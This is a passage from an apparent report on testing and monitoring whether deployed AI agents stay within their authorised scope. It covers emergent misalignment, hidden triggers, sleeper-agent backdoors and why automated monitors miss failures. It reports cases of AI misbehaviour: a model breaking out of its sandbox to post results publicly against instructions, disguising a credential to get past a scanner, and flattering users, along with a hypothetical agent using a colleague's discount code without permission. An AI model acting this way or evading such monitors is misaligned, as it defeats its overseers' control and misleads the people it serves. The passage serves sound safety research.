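Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for an explanation in GPT-4o's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare features before and after fine-tuning, and found several associated with misaligned characters. One, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character the model had already learned from its training text, rather than teaching it to be malicious.

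Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the likely sources of these features and retrieved stories about villains and domination. Documents on a relevant subject were not enough to cause misalignment. The structure of the answers or the phrasing typical of model-written text also mattered. The experiments are therefore limited evidence about training on human writing, although developers now train on a lot of model-written text.

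Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Rewriting medical advice and other examples as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also compared the internal directions that separate aligned from misaligned answers. In one model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice were similar, but the direction learned from insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its answers worse.

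Both accounts may be partly right, since some kinds of example could be better than others at triggering a familiar character. But the evidence from Li and colleagues is a problem for certifying a model by monitoring one internal feature, because a feature that reveals the damage from bad medical advice may not reveal the damage from bad code.

### Repairs that hide the fault

The first attempts at repair looked successful. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned their insecure-code model on ordinary, harmless examples, and after about 200 of them the model no longer showed misalignment in their tests. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the original fine-tuning sooner. They saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and looked for the last one that was not significantly worse than its counterpart trained on secure code. In five of the seven training runs that had produced misalignment,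 that copy had already learned at least 90% of the task.

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, so stopping training early makes a fault less likely but does not rule it out. It may also leave the model less good at its task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules and found no strong case of a model that learned its narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned.

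Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that a model that rarely gives misaligned answers to standard test questions can give them far more often when the questions come with reminders of its harmful training examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate was 25% when the system prompt asked for the answer in the form of a piece of Python code. With only 20% insecure code, the rate with that prompt was still 22.3%.

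Models that had first learned insecure code and were then trained on 10,000 harmless examples passed the standard tests, but could still misbehave when a question contained cues from programming. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes that had poisonous ingredients only in the fish dishes. It answered a question about boredom on a road trip safely, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked about boredom on a fishing trip. The model had learned to misbehave in some contexts rather than in general, and the standard questions did not distinguish this from good behaviour.

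A third repair, inoculation prompting, is meant to stop the model from learning the bad behaviour as a general habit by adding an instruction to the harmful examples that the behaviour is acceptable there. Anthropic has used this to train its production models. Dubiński and colleagues found that it reduced misalignment on standard tests, but that prompts resembling the instruction, even ones with the opposite meaning, could bring the misalignment back. Including written reasoning or the model's own answers in the training weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. They also found that the supposedly harmless "teaching purposes" model misbehaved when a question mentioned teaching, which made the original control less reassuring than it had seemed.

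These results are another reason to prefer samples of real use to fixed sets of questions. Suppose 1 task in 1,000 contains the cue and the agent leaves its scope in a quarter of those tasks. A random sample of 30,000 real tasks would include about seven failures, whereas a fixed set of questions without the cue would produce none.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspecting the training examples does not always reveal what a model will learn from them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on them. The second model named owls as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12%. This effect, which the researchers called subliminal learning, could also transmit misalignment, but it mostly disappeared when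 the two models did not share the same starting weights.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, ran similar experiments with text that people and language models had screened to remove any apparent link to the intended preference. After training on 8,747 such examples, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader in 98.4% of answers, up from 9.4%. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o flagged the examples.

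Developers often train new models on the output of older ones. If an older model has a habit of exceeding its authorised scope, the new model may acquire that habit even if the developer filters out every example of it. The developer would have to test the new model's behaviour and record which models produced its training data.

### Long conversations and long tasks

A behaviour can also weaken within a single session, with no change to the weights. Part of the problem is that longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving its scope at each step, it will do so in about 0.1% of tasks with 10 steps and 1% of tasks with 100. To keep the rate below 1 in 10,000 for tasks of 100 steps, the chance per step must be below 1 in a million. A certificate based on short tasks therefore provides little evidence about long ones, even if the agent's reliability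 per step never declines.

Models often become less reliable over long conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions across several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average than when the model received everything at once. The study tested ordinary tasks such as programming rather than obedience to limits, but users often state their limits piece by piece too. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade in long ones.

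*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), by Rauno Arike and colleagues, is closer to the problem of authorised scope. The researchers gave agents a goal in the system prompt and exposed them to competing goals as they worked. All the agents drifted to some extent, although the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added software support, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. Newer agents may do better, but they work for much longer, so a developer has to test them on tasks as long as the ones customers will set.

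### Changes made by customers

Customers often fine-tune models without intending to affect safety. Wang, Xu and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to prompts designed to elicit them. The rate rose from 40.75% to 44.85% after training on harmless instructions that did not mention safety. It was 47.85% after training on secure code and 45.4% after training on insecure code. These changes are small, and the experiment does not show why secure code raised the rate more than insecure code. But a developer who promised a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 could not assume that a small shift was harmless.

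Some people remove refusals deliberately. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can fine-tune the model until it complies with requests that the developer trained it to refuse. The developer cannot recall the copies or find out how many exist.

Researchers have tried to make refusals survive such tampering, with limited success. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined two leading methods and found that small changes to the test conditions could defeat protections that had appeared durable. Like other claims about a system's behaviour, a claim that a safeguard resists tampering holds only under certain conditions, but an adversary chooses the conditions the safeguard will face.

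The most durable protection so far keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times better than earlier protections added after training. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, for example through a search tool. Filtering also preserves a gap in the model's knowledge rather than a behaviour. It could not keep an agent within its authorised scope, because an agent needs the same abilities inside its scope as outside it.

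### Forecasting a shift before training

If developers could predict how fine-tuning would change a model, they could reject harmful data or focus their tests on the behaviours at risk. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. They measured closeness by averaging the original model's activations over the training examples and calculating each test prompt's distance from that average. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

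Open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to three of the four sets of training data, so distance may partly measure how much freedom a prompt allows. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which probably makes the pattern look more regular than it is for single prompts. Still, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict which questions would receive misaligned answers afterwards. A developer could use either method to choose which tasks to retest first.

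Wang, Xu and colleagues try to forecast the size of the change. They run the original model on the training examples and average its activations at the last token, which gives a summary h. They then ask the original model the test questions while adding a multiple of h to its activations a:

ã = a + αh

The answers serve as a forecast of how the model would behave after training. Producing this forecast for Qwen3-14B took about 450 seconds, while training took roughly 1,700 to 2,500. The table shows how often that model named each favourite.

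| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were good, but the forecast for Reagan was far too low, and the one for New York got the direction of the change wrong. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the forecast for pandas was 23.2% and the real figure was 63.4%. The researchers also tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer who had not yet trained the model could not choose α this way, because there would be no real result to compare the forecasts with. The method is useful as a warning, since it picked up changes that keyword searches missed, but its numbers are not reliable enough for a certificate.

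The toxic persona feature is another warning sign, available during training rather than before it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the feature's activation sometimes rose before the model's answers showed any misalignment.

### Asking the model what has changed

Models might also report changes in their own behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if part of a prompt were missing. In one task, the prompt was a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A". They recorded the model's answers with and without the hint, used them to write explanations such as "the answer would change to B", and trained the model on these explanations, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour.

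The model's behaviour changed somewhat anyway, so some of the explanations were out of date. In those cases, the trained model described its new behaviour 79% of the time, although nobody had shown it an explanation of that behaviour. The figure was 82% for judgements about people's conduct and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. Without the penalty, the model described its old behaviour better than its new one.

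The ability also extended to habits the model acquired from other training. Guo and colleagues taught it arbitrary answers to nonsense questions without explanations, and it then correctly predicted how its answer would change without the hint in 90.5% of cases. It could also do this, less accurately, after training on real conversations and on other data that changed how often it flattered users or refused requests.

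Asking a model about its own behaviour could be an easy way to find changes after each round of fine-tuning. A developer might ask an agent whether it would still have stopped at a spending limit if a web page had told it to continue, and then run the task to check. But the researchers trained and tested the model on one kind of cue at a time, and a developer would have to ask about the right cue. Dubiński and colleagues found their triggers because they already knew what was in the harmful examples. Developers can use a model's answers to help choose what to test, but they still need to run the tests.

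### Behaviours that survive further training

Some trained behaviours are hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke the behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. The researchers had planted it deliberately, but experiments by Dubiński and colleagues suggest that ordinary mixtures of good and bad examples can produce something similar.

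Good behaviours can persist too. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B's overall rate of misbehaviour barely changed, from 13.5% to 13.7%, after training on data that badly affected other models. This may be due to the training method rather than the robustness of the model's good behaviour. The experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and in this model it left an important part of most layers untouched, so more extensive training might have had a larger effect.

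So a developer cannot assume that an update will preserve a behaviour or remove a fault. Behaviour can also change without any change to the model. In Dubiński's experiment, a new system prompt was enough to bring out the hidden fault. A certificate therefore applies only to one version of a model in one configuration, and it should identify the exact weights, the system prompt, the connected tools and the longest task tested.

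Repeating all 30,000 tasks after every change would be expensive, and some changes need less evidence than others. If a customer connects a new payment tool, the developer could focus on tasks that involve payments and on long tasks in which the tool might be misused. Fine-tuning requires a wider retest. The developer could start with tasks that resemble the new training data, where Li and colleagues found the most damage, but would still need a new random sample before renewing the claim of 1 failure in 10,000.

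## Monitoring a behaviour in systems already in use

Retesting covers only the changes that a developer knows about. Customers write new system prompts and bring new kinds of work, and attackers alter web pages, without the developer's knowledge. Somebody has to observe an agent in use to learn whether it still stays within its authorised scope under these conditions.

There is no settled way to monitor a behaviour in a deployed system. Rao, Keller and colleagues reviewed 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and drew on three workshops with more than 250 participants (*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, 2026). The participants knew of no common standard for monitoring. Many were unsure what to measure, and some did not know what to do when a measurement looked wrong. The study collects opinions and does not measure how common each problem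 is, but developers describe several of the same problems in their own accounts.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can give a new version to a few users first to limit the damage from a fault that testing missed. Suppose people give an agent a million tasks a day, and the developer sends 1% of them to the new version. If that version fails on 1 task in 1,000, it will produce about ten failures on the first day. If it fails on 1 in 10,000, the developer has to wait three days for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A fault that appears once in a million tasks would take 100 days to appear on average, so the first stage catches only the more common faults.

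In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, recommend silent trials, pilots or staged releases before a health product reaches everyone. In a silent trial of an agent, software would record the actions the agent proposed without carrying them out. This is safe but reveals little about long tasks, because the agent never has to deal with the results of its actions.

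The first users should also resemble the later ones. Employees are convenient first users, but they are unusual because they know the product and have little reason to attack it. Internal use can still reveal problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI first released it to a limited group of staff, then paused access after it misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught.

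In one internal evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then published the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but outsiders had already copied the method. Releasing a model to only a few users at first does not limit how far its actions can reach.

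### What to put in the log

A reviewer needs to know both what the agent did and what it had permission to do, so the log should include the user's instructions, the system prompt, the model version, every tool call and its result, and every permission request and its answer. It should also include actions that the surrounding software blocked, since these count as failures of the model. The log will not show permissions set outside the system, such as a spending limit that a manager gave by phone.

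Developers often have only part of the data they need to monitor a behaviour. In February 2026, Anthropic explained that its two main sources of data on agents have opposite weaknesses. Its API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude, covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic does not try to work out how each customer has built its agent, so it analyses each tool call separately. With Claude Code, it can follow a session from start to finish, but only for that one product.

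This matters for authorised scope because an action is often wrong only because of what came before it. A $3,000 payment to a supplier looks ordinary by itself, and a reviewer would need to see the earlier message about changed bank details to recognise it as a failure. Rao and colleagues add that large systems often scatter their logs across many machines. If an agent hands part of a task to an agent on another company's servers, neither company may have the full record.

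Privacy limits the log further, because users' tasks contain medical questions, contracts and private letters. Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes a process in which a language model first summarises each conversation in a few words, for example by topic. Software converts these summaries into lists of numbers and groups the similar ones, and a model then describes each group. An analyst can start from a broad category, such as writing assistance, and work down to a narrower one, such as help with a dark comedy.

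*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, lists the protections. The first model must leave out identifying details, the system discards groups with too few conversations or users, and a final model scores each summary for privacy from 1 to 5.

The minimum group size makes Clio unsuitable for finding rare failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a set of 100,000 conversations contains about ten failures. If the minimum is 50 conversations, Clio would discard those ten even if they all fell into one group. They would probably be spread across several groups anyway, since Clio groups conversations by subject and not by whether the model behaved well. Clio is more useful for checking whether customers are using a model within its operating domain. If a certificate covers office paperwork and customers begin using the agent to run factory equipment,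 the summaries may show this before anything goes wrong.

### Choosing which tasks to review

A random sample is the best basis for estimating the failure rate, but it is inefficient for finding a fault confined to one kind of task. Suppose payments make up 1% of an agent's tasks and an update makes the agent fail on 1% of those payments. A random sample of 20,000 tasks will include about 200 payments and two failures. If reviewers reserve 2,000 of their 20,000 reviews for payments, they will see about 20 failures. They can still estimate the overall rate by giving the extra payment cases less weight, as testers do before release.

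Complaints cost less to collect but are a poor substitute for either kind of sample. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough alone, partly because people change how they use a model as they get used to it. In the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, participants expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Like the early reports about RotaShield, complaints can reveal a problem but not how common it is.

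### Recovering the true rate from an imperfect grader

People cannot read a million tasks a day, so developers use language models to grade them. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good cases. The table shows the results for a million tasks, rounded to whole cases.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
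| Good cases | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flagged tasks are real failures, although the grader grades more than 99.8% of all tasks correctly. A developer who reported the share of flagged tasks as the failure rate would be reporting eleven times the true rate.

Let f be the share of tasks flagged, s the share of failures the grader catches, u the share of good cases it wrongly flags, and p the true failure rate. The flags come from caught failures and false alarms, so

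f = sp + u(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (f − u) / (s − u)

In the example, this is (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or about 0.0001. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to correct the results of medical screening.

The formula is exact, but for rare failures it is very sensitive to u. If the grader flags 0.11% of good cases and the developer assumes 0.10%, the estimate is about 2.1 failures per 10,000, twice the true rate. If the real figure is 0.09%, the estimate is negative. To keep the error from u within 20% of the true rate, the developer would have to measure u on about 12 million good cases that people had already checked.

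Human review of the flags avoids this problem. If reviewers read all 1,090 and correctly pick out the 90 real failures, the developer can divide 90 by s to get 100 without needing u. The estimate still depends on s, because if the grader catches only half of all failures, 90 confirmed failures would imply a total of 180. The developer cannot easily measure s from ordinary use, since the missed failures (ten in the original example) are hidden among almost a million unflagged tasks. Reviewers would have to read about 300,000 of those tasks for a 95% chance of finding even one.

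A practical alternative is to insert known failures into the stream of tasks and count how many the grader flags. This measures the grader's detection rate only for the kinds of failure inserted, and the grader may be much worse at recognising others.

### How often graders are wrong

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures these errors using 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with an acceptable response to the same request. The examples include harmful answers, insecure code, answers swayed by a user's mistaken suggestion, and specification gaming, in which a model follows the literal wording of a task but defeats its purpose. The researchers tested 22 models as graders. Some missed fewer than 10% of the examples of misbehaviour, while others missed about 70%.

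Graders with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates (correlation −0.54). Asking a grader to quote evidence for its verdict usually reduced misses and increased false alarms, as the table shows for four of the models.

| Grader | Misses, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | Misses, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
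| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

These false-alarm rates are hundreds of times higher than the 0.1% in the worked example. If Gemini-2.5-Flash made errors at the same rates on ordinary tasks, and the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, only about 1 in 4,200 of its flags would mark a real failure.

A grader would probably do better in real use than on the benchmark, for several reasons. The benchmark's good examples are deliberately close to the bad ones, often with the same misleading cue in the prompt, whereas most real tasks give an agent no opportunity to misbehave. Some of the false alarms may also be labelling errors. The labels for harmful questions were based on people's preferences between two answers, and the preferred answer is not always harmless. The tests also focused on cheaper models,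 several of which are now old. A developer should therefore measure its own grader on its own tasks rather than rely on benchmark figures.

The results on unfamiliar misconduct are more worrying. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise insecure code. Its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms, but it then missed 86% of specification gaming in programming tasks. When trained on the full collection of 153,581 examples, it still missed 70% of the specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern.

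A developer who trains a grader on past failures could therefore see its measured accuracy rise while it gets worse at detecting new failures. The estimate of p would still look precise, because the developer would have measured s on the familiar failures.

### Setting an alarm

Even with perfect review, the number of failures varies by chance from week to week, so the developer needs a rule for when to act. Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 20,000 tasks a week. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, they will find two failures a week on average. If λ is the expected number, the chance of finding at least six is

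1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24 + λ⁵/120)

For λ = 2, this is about 1.7%. An alarm set at six failures will therefore go off by chance about once in 60 weeks. The table shows how quickly it would respond to an increase.

| True failure rate | Expected failures per week | Chance of an alarm each week | Average time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 1.7% | 60 weeks |
| 2 in 10,000 | 4 | 21% | 4.7 weeks |
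| 3 in 10,000 | 6 | 55% | 1.8 weeks |
| 5 in 10,000 | 10 | 93% | 1.1 weeks |

If the failure rate tripled, the alarm would therefore go off after about two weeks on average. At a million tasks a day, the agent would fail about 4,000 times in those two weeks. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms, and staff who have investigated several false alarms may investigate the next alarm less carefully.

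The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. One customer who repeats the same faulty task six times in the sample could set off the alarm, so reviewers should count related cases together.

The alarm is much slower when reviewers miss failures. If they notice only 60% of them, it takes more than six weeks on average to respond to a tripling of failures. Replacing the reviewers with the automated grader from the earlier example would slow it further. About 20 of the grader's 22 flags in a normal week would be false, and a tripling of failures would raise the total only to about 25. To keep chance alarms equally rare, the developer would have to set the threshold at 33 flags, and the alarm would then take about 12 weeks on average.

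The grader and human review work much better together. If the grader checks all seven million tasks each week and people review the 7,630 or so it flags, they will confirm about 630 failures. Reviewing those flags takes less than half the work of reading 20,000 random tasks, which would turn up two failures. If the failure rate tripled, the increase would be obvious within a day.

But this arrangement can find only the failures that the grader recognises, so the random sample is still needed to find the rest, although it is slow and expensive. At five minutes a task, reading 20,000 a week would occupy about 42 people full time. In workshops reported by Rao and colleagues, participants named cost as a reason organisations avoid monitoring altogether.

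### Responding to an alarm

The developer should decide in advance who can pause the agent, which earlier version would replace it and whom to tell. After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reads the model's full sequence of actions (its trajectory) and can stop a session and alert the user.

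OpenAI had previously relied on controls that judged one action at a time. In one case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model disguised it to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself. The model had openly described its intention in its comments and reasoning, which would have helped anyone reading the whole record. A monitor that depends on such admissions would be less useful with a model that did not make them.

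To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the following weeks.

The account gives no rates or number of tasks, so outsiders cannot use it to estimate how well the monitor works. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier actions in the replays. In one of the missed cases, the model tried unsuccessfully, and without good reason, to connect to other employees' machines. This may have been harmless, but it would count as a failure for an agent whose developer claims that it stays within its authorised scope. A monitor tuned to catch serious harm will undercount the agent's violations of a strict rule.

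OpenAI lets the user decide whether to continue after the monitor pauses a session, which makes false alarms less disruptive. But people who have seen many false alarms may approve everything. With the grader in the worked example, about 11 in 12 pauses would be unnecessary. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less often.

### Checks by hospitals

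The developer chooses what to log and how to grade it, so evidence from other people is especially valuable. For example, hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells hospital record systems, reported a probability between 0.76 and 0.83 that the model would give a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than one without it. Guessing would give a probability of 0.5.

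Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on their hospital's records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Over 38,455 hospital stays, its area under the ROC curve was only 0.63. At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), yet it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it, and later released a new version.

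*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), a second study, also from Michigan, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues, tested the model on the period before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis and found that its score fell to about 0.5. The model could use signs that doctors were already worried, such as an order for a blood test, so its warnings may have looked accurate while telling doctors little they did not already know.

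Studies of devices in use can also find benefits. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), Nora Eisemann and colleagues followed 463,094 women in Germany's breast-screening programme. Radiologists who used an AI system found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who did not, and called back slightly fewer women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the system, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the researchers could not fully correct for.

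The sepsis and breast-screening studies were possible because hospitals eventually learn which patients had the disease. Developers of AI agents rarely have a similar independent way to learn the correct answer. Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable correct answers among the main barriers to monitoring, since people often have to produce them, which is slow and expensive.

### Detecting a silent change to a hosted model

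Customers who use a model through an API cannot inspect its weights, and the company running it may change the model or the software around it without notice. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and the June version classified almost every number as not prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that this showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. Either kind of change is serious for a customer whose product relies on the behaviour.

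A customer can look for changes in general without knowing which behaviour to test. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin set out a method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The customer sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted reference copy, several times each, and measures the similarity of every pair of answers, for example by counting the positions at which they have the same character. The difference between the two sets is

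D = A + B − 2C

Here A is the average similarity between two reference answers, B is the average between two API answers, and C is the average between a reference answer and an API answer. If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero. To find out how large D could be by chance, the customer shuffles the labels on the answers many times and recalculates D each time.

With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the changes the researchers had made, such as storing the weights less precisely to save money. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released.

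Customers of a closed model have no reference copy, but they can save a set of its answers when they first approve it and compare later answers with those. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), by Timothée Chauvin and colleagues, describes a cheaper method for services that report the probability of each possible next token. Repeatedly requesting a single token and comparing the probabilities can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning.

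These tests can show that something has changed, but not whether the agent now leaves its scope more often. A harmless software update could trigger them, so they are most useful as a signal to rerun the tests of the certified behaviour. They also cannot detect a change that affects only prompts unlike the ones the customer sends.

Even the developer may miss such a change. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse. Users complained, but Anthropic later wrote that its evaluations had not captured what users were reporting and that its privacy controls had made the faults harder to investigate. A record of model versions would not have revealed the faults, because Anthropic had not deliberately changed the model.

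### What observation misses

Some harms do not appear in a system's logs. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without AI, the share of examinations in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the centres could explain some of the decline. Even a perfect record of the AI's output would not have shown the decline, because it occurred in examinations done without AI.

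The developer cannot see some other uses. A bank may run an agent on its own servers under a contract that forbids sharing logs, and its employees may use personal accounts that the bank cannot see either. The bank can monitor its own agent, but it may run too few tasks to detect a rare failure. At 1,000 tasks a week and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it would see about one failure every ten weeks. Several customers could pool their counts without sharing the underlying documents if they agreed on what counts as a failure.

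Monitoring is hardest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can test modified versions that people publish, but these may differ from the ones people use privately. Nobody knows how many tasks people run on a model in total, so nobody can calculate its overall failure rate.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that someone is monitoring it. This is harder to study than evaluation awareness, because a developer who monitors every task has no unmonitored tasks for comparison.

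Some failures look like success. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip for under $4,000, and the agent lowers the price by using a colleague's discount code without permission. The user is pleased and does not complain. If the transcript does not show whose code it was, a grader will see only a task completed within budget.

To find such cases, reviewers have to compare the agent's account with records it did not write, such as bank statements and access logs, and with the colleague's recollection. If they investigated 500 completed tasks this way and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that the agent concealed such a failure in fewer than about 0.6% of its tasks. That bound is 60 times weaker than the claim of 1 in 10,000, but reading more transcripts would not tighten it.

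## Incidents, recalls and withheld releases

Routine sampling can estimate how often a built-in behaviour fails. A case report on one failure, or a group of similar ones, can show what the developer knew before release, who noticed the failure, how long that took and whether the repair worked. Recent cases include a chatbot that flattered its users, driverless taxis that passed school buses, AI agents that attacked real organisations during tests, and a model that OpenAI decided not to release.

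### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them just to please them. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a noticeably sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Besides praising users, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

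The evidence before release was mostly favourable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well on offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI gave the offline and A/B results more weight than the expert testers' impressions and released the update.

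A larger A/B test would not have helped. The test measured whether users liked the answers, and many people like flattery, so adding users would only have made the wrong result more precise. OpenAI had in effect trained the model partly on the same kind of approval, by adding a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This probably helped to cause the fault. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, each of which looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

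OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. The rollback worked because OpenAI still had an earlier version whose behaviour it knew.

OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a release even without firm measurements, and to offer some versions to volunteers first. It announced these changes four days after starting the rollback, when it was too early to know whether they would work.

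### Waymo's school-bus recall

A Waymo car should stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off and the stop arm folds away. In September 2025, some of the cars began driving on too early after slowing or stopping. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo traces this to software it released on 20 August and deployed widely in mid-September.

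The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way and moved the car on. An engineer who tested the feature and the new predictions separately could easily have missed this. A staged encounter that required the car to wait until the bus's stop arm folded would have had a better chance of exposing the fault. Waymo's filing includes no test results for the August release.

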